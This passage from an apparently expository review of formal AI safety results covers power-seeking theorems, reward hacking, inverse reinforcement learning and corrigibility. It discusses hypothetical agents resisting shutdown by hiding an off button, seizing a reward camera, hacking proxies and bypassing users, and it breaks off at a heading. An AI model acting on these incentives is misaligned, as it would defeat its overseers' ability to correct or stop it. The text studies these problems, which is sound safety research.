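The 2021 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, is n-fold retargetable from A to B if each setting that leads it to choose A has n permuted versions that lead it to choose B, with no version counted twice. At least n times as many settings therefore lead to B as to A. The robot at the fork is threefold retargetable from "off" to the rooms.

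Many procedures meet this condition without being guaranteed to act optimally. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Another tries actions at random for a while, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the one that looks best. A procedure that always chooses death does not meet the condition.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player searches many rooms for keys and treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so nobody can retarget it to other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore produce agents that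 seek power for most settings of the reward. It is plausible that more capable methods will be more retargetable, since a method that can train agents for many tasks must respond to changes in the reward. But retargetability also lets developers choose the reward, and they don't choose it at random, so what holds for most settings may not hold for the ones they choose.

The result also depends heavily on whether rewards are assigned to actions or to later outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we permute rewards for first moves, at least four times as many reward functions favour a fatal move as favour the ladder, but if we permute rewards for the situations the player can reach later, most favour the ladder. Only the second result is evidence for instrumental convergence, and it applies only to agents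 whose goals concern later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also as less useful in practice.

### From reward functions to trained agents

A trained agent need not adopt its reward function as a goal, but training does select the goal it learns. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both facts. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, experimenters trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with its training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

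Suppose a trained agent comes to our robot's fork. It has never seen the fork, and from there it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards for shutdown and for the three rooms didn't affect its training, so we can permute them without leaving the training-compatible set. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward once but a room's reward on every step it spends there. So if shutdown was optimal, its reward must have been higher than each room's, and swapping it with a room's reward makes that room the better choice.

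This works if the robot is patient enough that repeated visits to a room outweigh a single visit to the off state. The robot enters a room on its second step and stays, so its discounted number of visits is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is more than 1/2. In general, if n such states are within reach, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, which is again 3/4 for three rooms.

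The theorem also assumes that rewards are not negative, since a robot that loses a point for every step would have reason to turn itself off. The hardest assumptions to defend are that the agent learns a goal at all and that it is equally likely to learn any goal in the set. The second implies that training has no influence on what the agent wants in unfamiliar states. The CoinRun agent's behaviour suggests otherwise, because its mistakes in the new levels were consistent and came from what it had learned in the old ones. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. Their theorem shows what would follow if training picked goals in this way, so it does not establish that training will produce goals that favour power.

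Turner has rejected the whole approach. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post explaining the theory. Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it presents an unrealistic picture of reward functions, which in training serve to adjust the network.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, then described both of the power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments. Almost every function that gives the right answers to 992 addition problems gets other addition problems wrong, so a counting argument would predict that a network trained on those 992 can't add. In fact, networks trained this way do generalise to new problems. This is a strong objection to inferring that an outcome is likely because most functions produce it, but it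 gives no reason to think that trained agents will avoid seeking power. Turner also excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously from this criticism, and remains worried about people building agents and giving them large projects.

### Does "most" mean "likely"?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), criticizes the theorems for "designer neutrality", meaning that they assume almost nothing about the people who build the systems, although we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Turner and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2021, noting that counting permutations treats all of them as equally plausible and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

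*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives an example about human values. Someone meets an old lady who wants to cross the street, and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four outcomes, 18 give a crime the highest value. This is the same proportion as for the robot at the fork, but it doesn't mean that a passer-by is 75% likely to commit a crime. People's values aren't assigned at random, and Thorstad argues that the values of an intelligent machine trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment wouldn't be either.

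A defender can accept all this and still find the count useful, because it shows that an agent which accepts shutdown has rather special goals, so something has to select for them. We have far less experience of how machines come by their values than of how people do. Thorstad's main reason for optimism is that language models understand human morality well. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The refusal is some evidence of what the model understands, but little evidence of what a more capable system would do if it could gain power.

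Thorstad also objects that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the robot's single off state with "Dreamland", a network of nine connected states in which it only counts sheep. The robot can stay in any of these states but can never leave the network. There are now twelve outcomes, nine of them in Dreamland, so with independent and identically distributed rewards the robot is best off in Dreamland with probability 9/12. The theorem that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most will enter Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if this prediction is right, designers have an easy fix for power-seeking. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can learn little about real agents from the fact that shutdown is a single state in the model.

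The prediction is surely wrong, because an agent that wants coffee gets none in any of the nine states. The natural fix is to count only outcomes that the agent's goals are likely to distinguish. Most goals people would give a machine do distinguish between working in a kitchen and working in a garage, but that knowledge about goals isn't in the theorem.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which the 2024 paper calls the "wise fool" problem. This objection is weaker against the later work, because Turner and Tadepalli need only retargetability and Tarsney's version doesn't use reinforcement learning.

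### Can we rank options by power?

Tarsney tries to establish what is true in instrumental convergence with as few assumptions as possible. In the model, an agent makes a series of choices, some with results that depend on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, which is a substantial assumption. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

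In this setting, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves a result for each. In the table, the agent chooses between options X and Y, where X gives more power.

| X gives more power than Y because | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Chooses X more often than Y |
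| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside the range of X's, so X extends the range in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside the range of X's after a relabelling of outcomes | Chooses X more often than Y |

These results support some of the traditional candidates for instrumental goals, including survival and gathering information. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others available too. Free information can't shrink the range of available lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it.

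However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and these definitions may not rank such options. Tarsney proves that no definition can fill every gap. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option X lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Option Y lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, expects a utility of 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, expects 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. So whether a random agent is more likely to choose X or Y depends on how many agents are easy to please, and to predict that we have to know something about how agents get their goals.

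Tarsney finds the thesis more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any expected-utility maximiser. How much an agent would risk to gain it depends on the agent's prospects without it. On a scale where the agent's worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, an agent whose prospects without absolute power are worth 0.5 will accept up to a 50% chance of the worst outcome, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 will accept only up to 5%. An AI system that is one of many, none of them able to dominate the rest, may never have a chance at absolute power, and then the theorems are much less informative about what it will do.

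### From power to catastrophe

These theorems establish that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting." Money is useful for most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An agent can also seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense for a benign purpose, such as saving whales.

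An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other pizza just by suggesting it, which gives each of them absolute power. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power tends to limit another's. But neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues prove when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

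Gallow's results also count against quickly inferring that agents will seek domination because they tend to keep their options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few aims are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. These findings agree with the theorems about options, but an argument about domination would have to show much more. The agent would also have to succeed, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat that as a separate question from whether it would try.

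A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to describing harm to people. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximise its total utility across all regions. As Thorstad summarises the result, the agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region whose resources would gain it more utility elsewhere. The model therefore implies that people are in danger if the agent places too little value on what happens in their region. It does not show whether training would produce such an agent.

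## What do theorems say about learning human values and rewarding the right behaviour?

Developers who can't write down what people want can try to have a machine infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this by working backwards from a policy to the reward function behind it. Its methods need a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their actions. People don't fit the simplest assumption, that they always act optimally, so the machine has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it from the same evidence.

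### One behaviour, many sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is π, every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits the person's behaviour perfectly.

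Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot always handles the vase with care. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses well | High for an intact vase |
| Always chooses the worst option | High for a broken vase |
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |

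Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They already assume that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation won't help it identify the right reward function.

The robot's regret can be large. For any reward function R, suppose the best available policy is worth b and the worst is worth a. A robot whose policy is worth J has a regret of b − J if the owner wants R, and J − a if the owner wants −R. These add up to b − a, the maximum regret, so the robot's regret is at least half of that in one of the two cases.

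The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a few symbols to a program for the right pair can reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse it back, so a pair with the opposite values is about as simple as the right one. The last two pairs in the table are close to the simplest possible, since they contain little besides the policy. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. One could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but that requires already knowing the right pair.

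Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is much more complex than those two. It has to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and the result about opposite values doesn't depend on it.

The way around the theorem is to make a normative assumption, a belief about people's values or rationality that can't come from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. One might be that people usually succeed at easy things they try to do, which would rule out an owner who wants the vase broken but always fails to break it.

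In a subtler, harder case from the paper, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Reading the algorithm in Alice's head could show which explanation is right, but only to someone who knew what its variables stood for. A language model is trained on many human judgements about cases like this and can probably imitate them well. Developers who rely on those judgements are making a normative assumption, though perhaps a sensible one.

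### When the model of people is slightly wrong

Most methods assume that people are roughly rational. In the Boltzmann model, a person takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of taking that action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 2 and one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, the person picks the better one about 88% of the time.

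Even if this model is exactly right, behaviour does not determine a single reward function. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this partial identifiability and explains it informally: people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other:

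- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function of the state.

Potential shaping might, for example, add reward when the robot enters the kitchen and subtract reward when it leaves. Over the whole future, these changes cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state.

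Skalse and Abate then ask which errors in the behavioural model leave the conclusions intact. If the method assumes that people act optimally, any error can make the conclusions wrong. By contrast, a method based on the Boltzmann model still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if any error is confined to β. But with any of the standard models, an error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can make the conclusions wrong.

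Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a small error of this kind can lead to a large error in the inferred values. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they are opposites. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) introduced distances of this type in *STARC* and proved that they bound worst-case regret from above and below. Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the truth, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

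Suppose a person discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step and prefers option A, worth 1, to option B, worth nothing. The machine assumes a factor of 0.98. It could infer that A is worth 1 and that B gives a reward of −980 now and 1,000 on the next step. With a factor of 0.98, B is worth −980 + 980 = 0, so the explanation fits the person's behaviour. With the true factor, B is worth −980 + 990 = 10, so a robot that maximises the inferred rewards using the true factor will choose B.

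Near-indifference causes a similar problem. If β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses A 50.25% of the time when A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time when B is worth 0.01 more. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these two people apart, yet a machine that maximises value would always choose A for the first person and B for the second.

These are worst cases. The inference about B is strange, and a method biased toward small or sparse rewards would probably not make it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of allowed reward functions so that such pairs can't occur, but this works only if the restricted set contains the true reward function. A probabilistic version of the theory might show that serious errors are rare, which would be more useful to developers than another worst-case result.

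### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

If the true reward function is out of reach, developers have to train on an approximation, or proxy. Reward hacking is what happens when an agent does well by the proxy and badly by the true reward function. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards, or returns, of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

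J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by one reward function and makes things worse by the other.

Suppose a robot mops floors and polishes windows. Let x be the expected number of floors it mops and y the expected number of windows it polishes. The owner values a window half as much as a floor, so the true return is x + 0.5y. The manufacturer counts them equally, so the proxy is x + y. If the robot mops one fewer floor and polishes 1.5 more windows, the proxy rises by 0.5 and the true return falls by 0.25.

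Such changes nearly always exist, for a geometric reason. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times the expected (discounted) number of times the policy does so. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which return rises fastest. Here the arrows are (1, 0.5) for the true return and (1, 1) for the proxy, about 18 degrees apart. A step from one policy to another raises a return if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that return's arrow, and lowers it if the angle is greater. If the arrows point in different directions, some steps raise one return and lower the other.

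Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains even a small region in which the policy can be varied in every direction, an unhackable pair of reward functions must either rank all the policies in the set in the same order or include a reward function that is indifferent between them all. The set of all policies contains such a region, because an agent can always adjust its action probabilities slightly. So do the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy reward and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic.

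The theorem no longer applies if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all the same. In their example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The owner values each room at 1, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot either cleans or skips each room for certain, but if the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning just the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 0.9 to the owner, while cleaning just the kitchen for certain scores 0 and is worth 1.

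Even with finitely many policies, it is easy to choose a bad proxy. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is unsafe, because it scores the first two rooms above the third even though they are worth only 2.5 together.

Hackable does not mean hacked. In the example with floors and windows, only about a tenth of the directions that raise the proxy lower the true return, and the steepest route up the proxy raises both. Trouble starts when the robot runs out of time and has to trade one task for the other. Say it has three hours, and in an hour it can mop one floor or polish 1.5 windows:

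| Use of the three hours | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| All on floors | 3 | 3 |
| Two on floors, one on windows | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| All on windows | 4.5 | 2.25 |

This helps explain a pattern that Skalse and colleagues report from earlier experiments, in which training first raises both the true and proxy returns, then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. In one set of experiments they cite, hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also concede that their definition may be too strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, even though a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change is not a practical concern.

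*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves. If the base policy is that of a cleaner who spends two hours on floors and one on windows, the manufacturer's proxy is hackable in this sense too, because optimising it gives a true return of 2.25, while the cleaner achieves 2.75. If the base policy is to do nothing, the proxy isn't hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this weaker kind of hackability for the repaired proxies it studies. That is useful, but it guarantees only that the result will be no worse than the base policy, so the guarantee is weak if the base policy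 is poor.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, or use methods such as imitation that don't maximise a reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward function to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone uses it.

### Low error on the data, high regret in use

Many proxies today are learned. Developers collect examples, train a reward model on people's judgements of them, and measure its average error on similar examples. In a 2024 paper, Skalse, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and others showed that a small average error does not guarantee low regret.

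A small example shows why. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 recorded cases a robot cleans the room properly, which is worth 10, and in the remaining case it sweeps the dirt under the rug, which is worth −9. The reward model correctly assigns 10 to proper cleaning but assigns 11 to sweeping dirt under the rug. That is an error of 20 in one case, so the average error across all the cases is 0.02. A robot trained on this model will sweep the dirt under the rug every time, and its regret is 19.

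If the data never change, a low enough average error does rule this out. For the rug to look better than cleaning, the model's errors on the two must add up to at least 19. The average error is smallest when all of that falls on the rare case, which gives 0.019. Any model with a lower average error ranks the two correctly. But if the rug appears only once in a million cases, the threshold falls to 0.000019. For any fixed average error above zero, some data set includes the bad behaviour so rarely that a model with that error can still rank it above the good behaviour.

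We can also derive a general bound. The learned reward function can mislead us by overrating the policy it favours or by underrating the truly best one. Let ε be the average size of its error on the data. Suppose neither policy encounters any situation more than C times as often as the data do. Then the average error on each policy's own behaviour is at most Cε, and so

regret per step ≤ 2Cε.

In the example, the rug comes up 1,000 times as often for the robot as it does in the data, so C is 1,000 and the bound is 40. This bound is correct but too large to be useful. The bound becomes useful when the data cover every behaviour that matters, or when training keeps the robot close to behaviour that people have already judged. The second option may rule out the best policy, because the data may hardly cover it. A penalty for departing from familiar behaviour does not give a strong bound by itself.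 For example, a policy that uses the rug in 5% of cases instead of 0.1% still behaves much as before, but C is already 50.

### How much must people and machines communicate?

The results so far concern one person's values or one reward function. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much several people and AI systems must communicate to agree about several objectives. There are N agents and M objectives. Each objective has a task with up to D states, and is a function f that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state is the actual one. They exchange messages and update their beliefs rationally until, for each objective, any two agents' expectations of f differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

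Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, whatever method they use and however much computing power they have. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree. For a natural class of methods in which each bit changes beliefs only gradually, the bound is M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. The number of states now matters as well. A task described by 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states.

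Nayebi concludes from this that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the general bound alone doesn't establish that. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, the expression comes to about 660,000 bits before an unknown constant factor. That is 83 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. The task would be intractable only if the number of objectives were enormous, for instance one for every state of a large task, or if the number of bits also depended on D. Human values may well overlap enough to need far fewer objectives than that. Nayebi recommends looking for small sets of values that most people accept, and proposes corrigibility as one.

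Nayebi gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power would need vastly more steps to meet a lenient standard of agreement than there are atoms in the universe. This number is an upper bound for one protocol. It shows that the protocol is hopeless, but doesn't rule out a better one.

The paper's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" rests mainly on a result about sampling. Suppose two agents learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, and their beliefs differ only about a very rare state. If the difference has size ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to start resolving it. A state that turns up once in a million samples on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples. Nayebi constructs cases in which ν shrinks like e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the agents need on the order of 5 × 10²¹ samples for only 50 states.

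This shows that uniform testing will miss rare disagreements. It leads to reward hacking only if we also assume that some of the missed states have high proxy reward and low true value, and that the trained agent can find them and bring them about. If a bad state stays as rare in use as it was in testing, the expected harm may be tiny. The danger is that optimisation makes a rare event common, as in the rug example. Nayebi therefore advises concentrating tests on the parts of the state space where mistakes would be most serious, rather than testing evenly. That works only if someone can identify those parts in advance.

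### Would an advanced agent interfere with its own reward?

An agent might also raise its reward by corrupting the process that produces it, for example by tampering with a sensor. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state description included the effects of tampering. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would probably interfere with the reward process anyway, because their evidence about their goal would be ambiguous.

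Imagine that a camera inspects the room and sends the robot a score. The robot can explain its past rewards in two ways: they depend on how clean the room is, or they depend on what the camera sends. Both fit everything it has seen. It can test them by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera. If the reward arrives, the robot has reason to take control of the camera and keep anyone from interfering. The argument relies on six assumptions, which in plain terms are roughly these:

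- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and plans accordingly.
- It has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- Testing the explanations against each other costs little.
- If theory doesn't rule out a way of taking control of the reward, an agent with enough available actions can probably find one.
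- An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Since several of these are claims about what is likely, the result is a structured argument and not a theorem.

The third and fourth assumptions depend on each other. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of reward by running the test if the room itself is what matters, and gains 1,000 if the camera is what matters. The test is then worthwhile whenever the robot gives the camera explanation a probability above 1 in 1,001. To prevent the test from being worthwhile, designers would need a very strong bias towards the intended goal, a large loss from testing, or a small gain. An agent that values reward only within a short episode, in a sealed room, would gain little from controlling the camera for years. The last two assumptions are weakest for systems with few ways of affecting the world.

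A further premise is that the agent plans in order to obtain whatever it thinks reward depends on. Turner's objection to the power-seeking theorems applies here too, since a trained network need not pursue reward at all. Agents that do learn to pursue reward could still be a concern, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces them.

The argument also assumes that the right explanation is among those the agent can consider. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study what happens when it isn't. Their agent chooses the best action according to its world model and updates that model on the data its actions produce. If none of its possible models is correct, it can settle into bad behaviour whose results seem to justify it. For example, a chatbot that can't distinguish approval from accuracy agrees with its users, receives approval, and takes this as evidence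 that it was right. Using a theorem from economics, Xu and colleagues show that any behaviour such an agent settles into must belong to a set of behaviours that can justify itself in this way. Larger rewards for good behaviour may therefore have no effect, but giving the agent a wider or better set of possible models might help. In their experiments, six families of language models showed the predicted patterns of behaviour, though behaviour alone can't establish that the language models hold the mistaken beliefs the theory describes.

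## Can an agent be proved to accept correction and shutdown?

Mistakes in a machine's goals matter less if people can switch the machine off and fix them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with such corrections. At a minimum, a corrigible agent

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers
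- repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other agents.

Most formal work concentrates on shutdown, the crudest form of correction. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but gives it no reason to cause or prevent the press. They also wanted the agent to build only machines that obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal. They found no function that does all of this.

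### Why simple fixes fail

The obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down after a press. Suppose the cleaning robot expects to earn 10 from a day's work, or c for shutting down if its owner presses the button. The probability of a press is 0.5. The robot can give up 1 unit of work to hide the button, which lowers that probability to 0.1, or to annoy the owner, which raises it to 0.9.

| Action | Expected utility |
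|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c |
| Hide the button | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c |
| Annoy the owner | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c |

The robot hides the button if c is below 7.75 and annoys the owner if c is above 10.25. The less reward the robot loses by using these tricks, the closer c has to be to 10. Soares and colleagues prove in general that such an agent resists shutdown if the reward for it is too low and seeks shutdown if the reward is too high. The right value also changes with how much the agent expects to earn, so a robot that suddenly expects to earn 100 will start hiding the button.

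Stuart Armstrong's method of "utility indifference" adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work, U_S the one for shutting down properly, and a the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The agent gets U_N if nobody presses it, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The correction f(a) makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not sacrifice any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

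However, the agent has no incentive to ensure that the machines it builds will stop. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and adding a feature that stops the machinery when the button is pressed takes an extra minute, which lowers U_N. Leaving the feature out lowers U_S if the button is pressed, but f(a) rises to compensate. So the agent leaves it out, however dangerous the machinery is.

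The agent also has an incentive to press its own button after bad luck, as if pressing it prevented the bad luck. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and building the arm is worth 10.

The theorem about the probability of a press covers only manipulation that lowers the agent's normal utility, so it is not the general guarantee against manipulation that it appeared to be. Soares and colleagues could find this gap with a hypothetical coin toss because the proposal was stated exactly. They suggest that the incentive to build the arm might disappear if the agent reasoned counterfactually, asking what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of conditionally, asking what it would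 expect on learning that nobody had. The problem with the machinery looks harder to fix because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

### Can uncertainty make a machine defer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead models a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

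Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off yields 0. If the human never errs, deferring yields 0.6, because the human allows the action only when it is good. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, deferring yields

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e,

which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4.

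If the action is good with probability p, the robot prefers deferring to acting only when the human's error rate e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Both numbers are the robot's own estimates, so an overconfident robot stops deferring too early.

"Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives two other reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning about human preferences, or it might value this but be uncertain whether it would learn the preferences people actually have. In the example, this uncertainty has the same effect as a larger e.

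Deference can also fail when the human is perfectly rational but the two sides know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, shows this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user knows which of two operating systems is running, and the assistant knows which one its code was written for. Suppose each combination is equally likely and running the code has these values:

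| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the old system | +4 | −2 |
| Code for the new system | −6 | +6 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running it yields an average of −1 on the old system and +2 on the new one, so the user says yes only on the new system, and the average result is 1. The assistant can do better by running old-system code without asking, which yields 1 on average, and asking only about new-system code. The user can then infer that the code is for the new system and refuse it on the old one, so these cases yield 3 on average. The overall average is 2, so an assistant that shares the user's goals will sometimes bypass the user. With these numbers, the assistant has no reason to do so if it can say which code it has, because an informed user achieves an average of 2.5.

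All these results require a machine whose goal already matches the human's, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building one a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues describe an agent with the wrong goal, which tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction but isn't sure how. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty leads to deference only if the right goal is among those the machine considers, and training a model to ask permission doesn't establish that it is.

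*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it acts as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. Such an agent gains nothing by preventing the request. The method meets most of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set, and an extension addresses any new agents that the agent creates.

### When does an agent interfere with its off switch?

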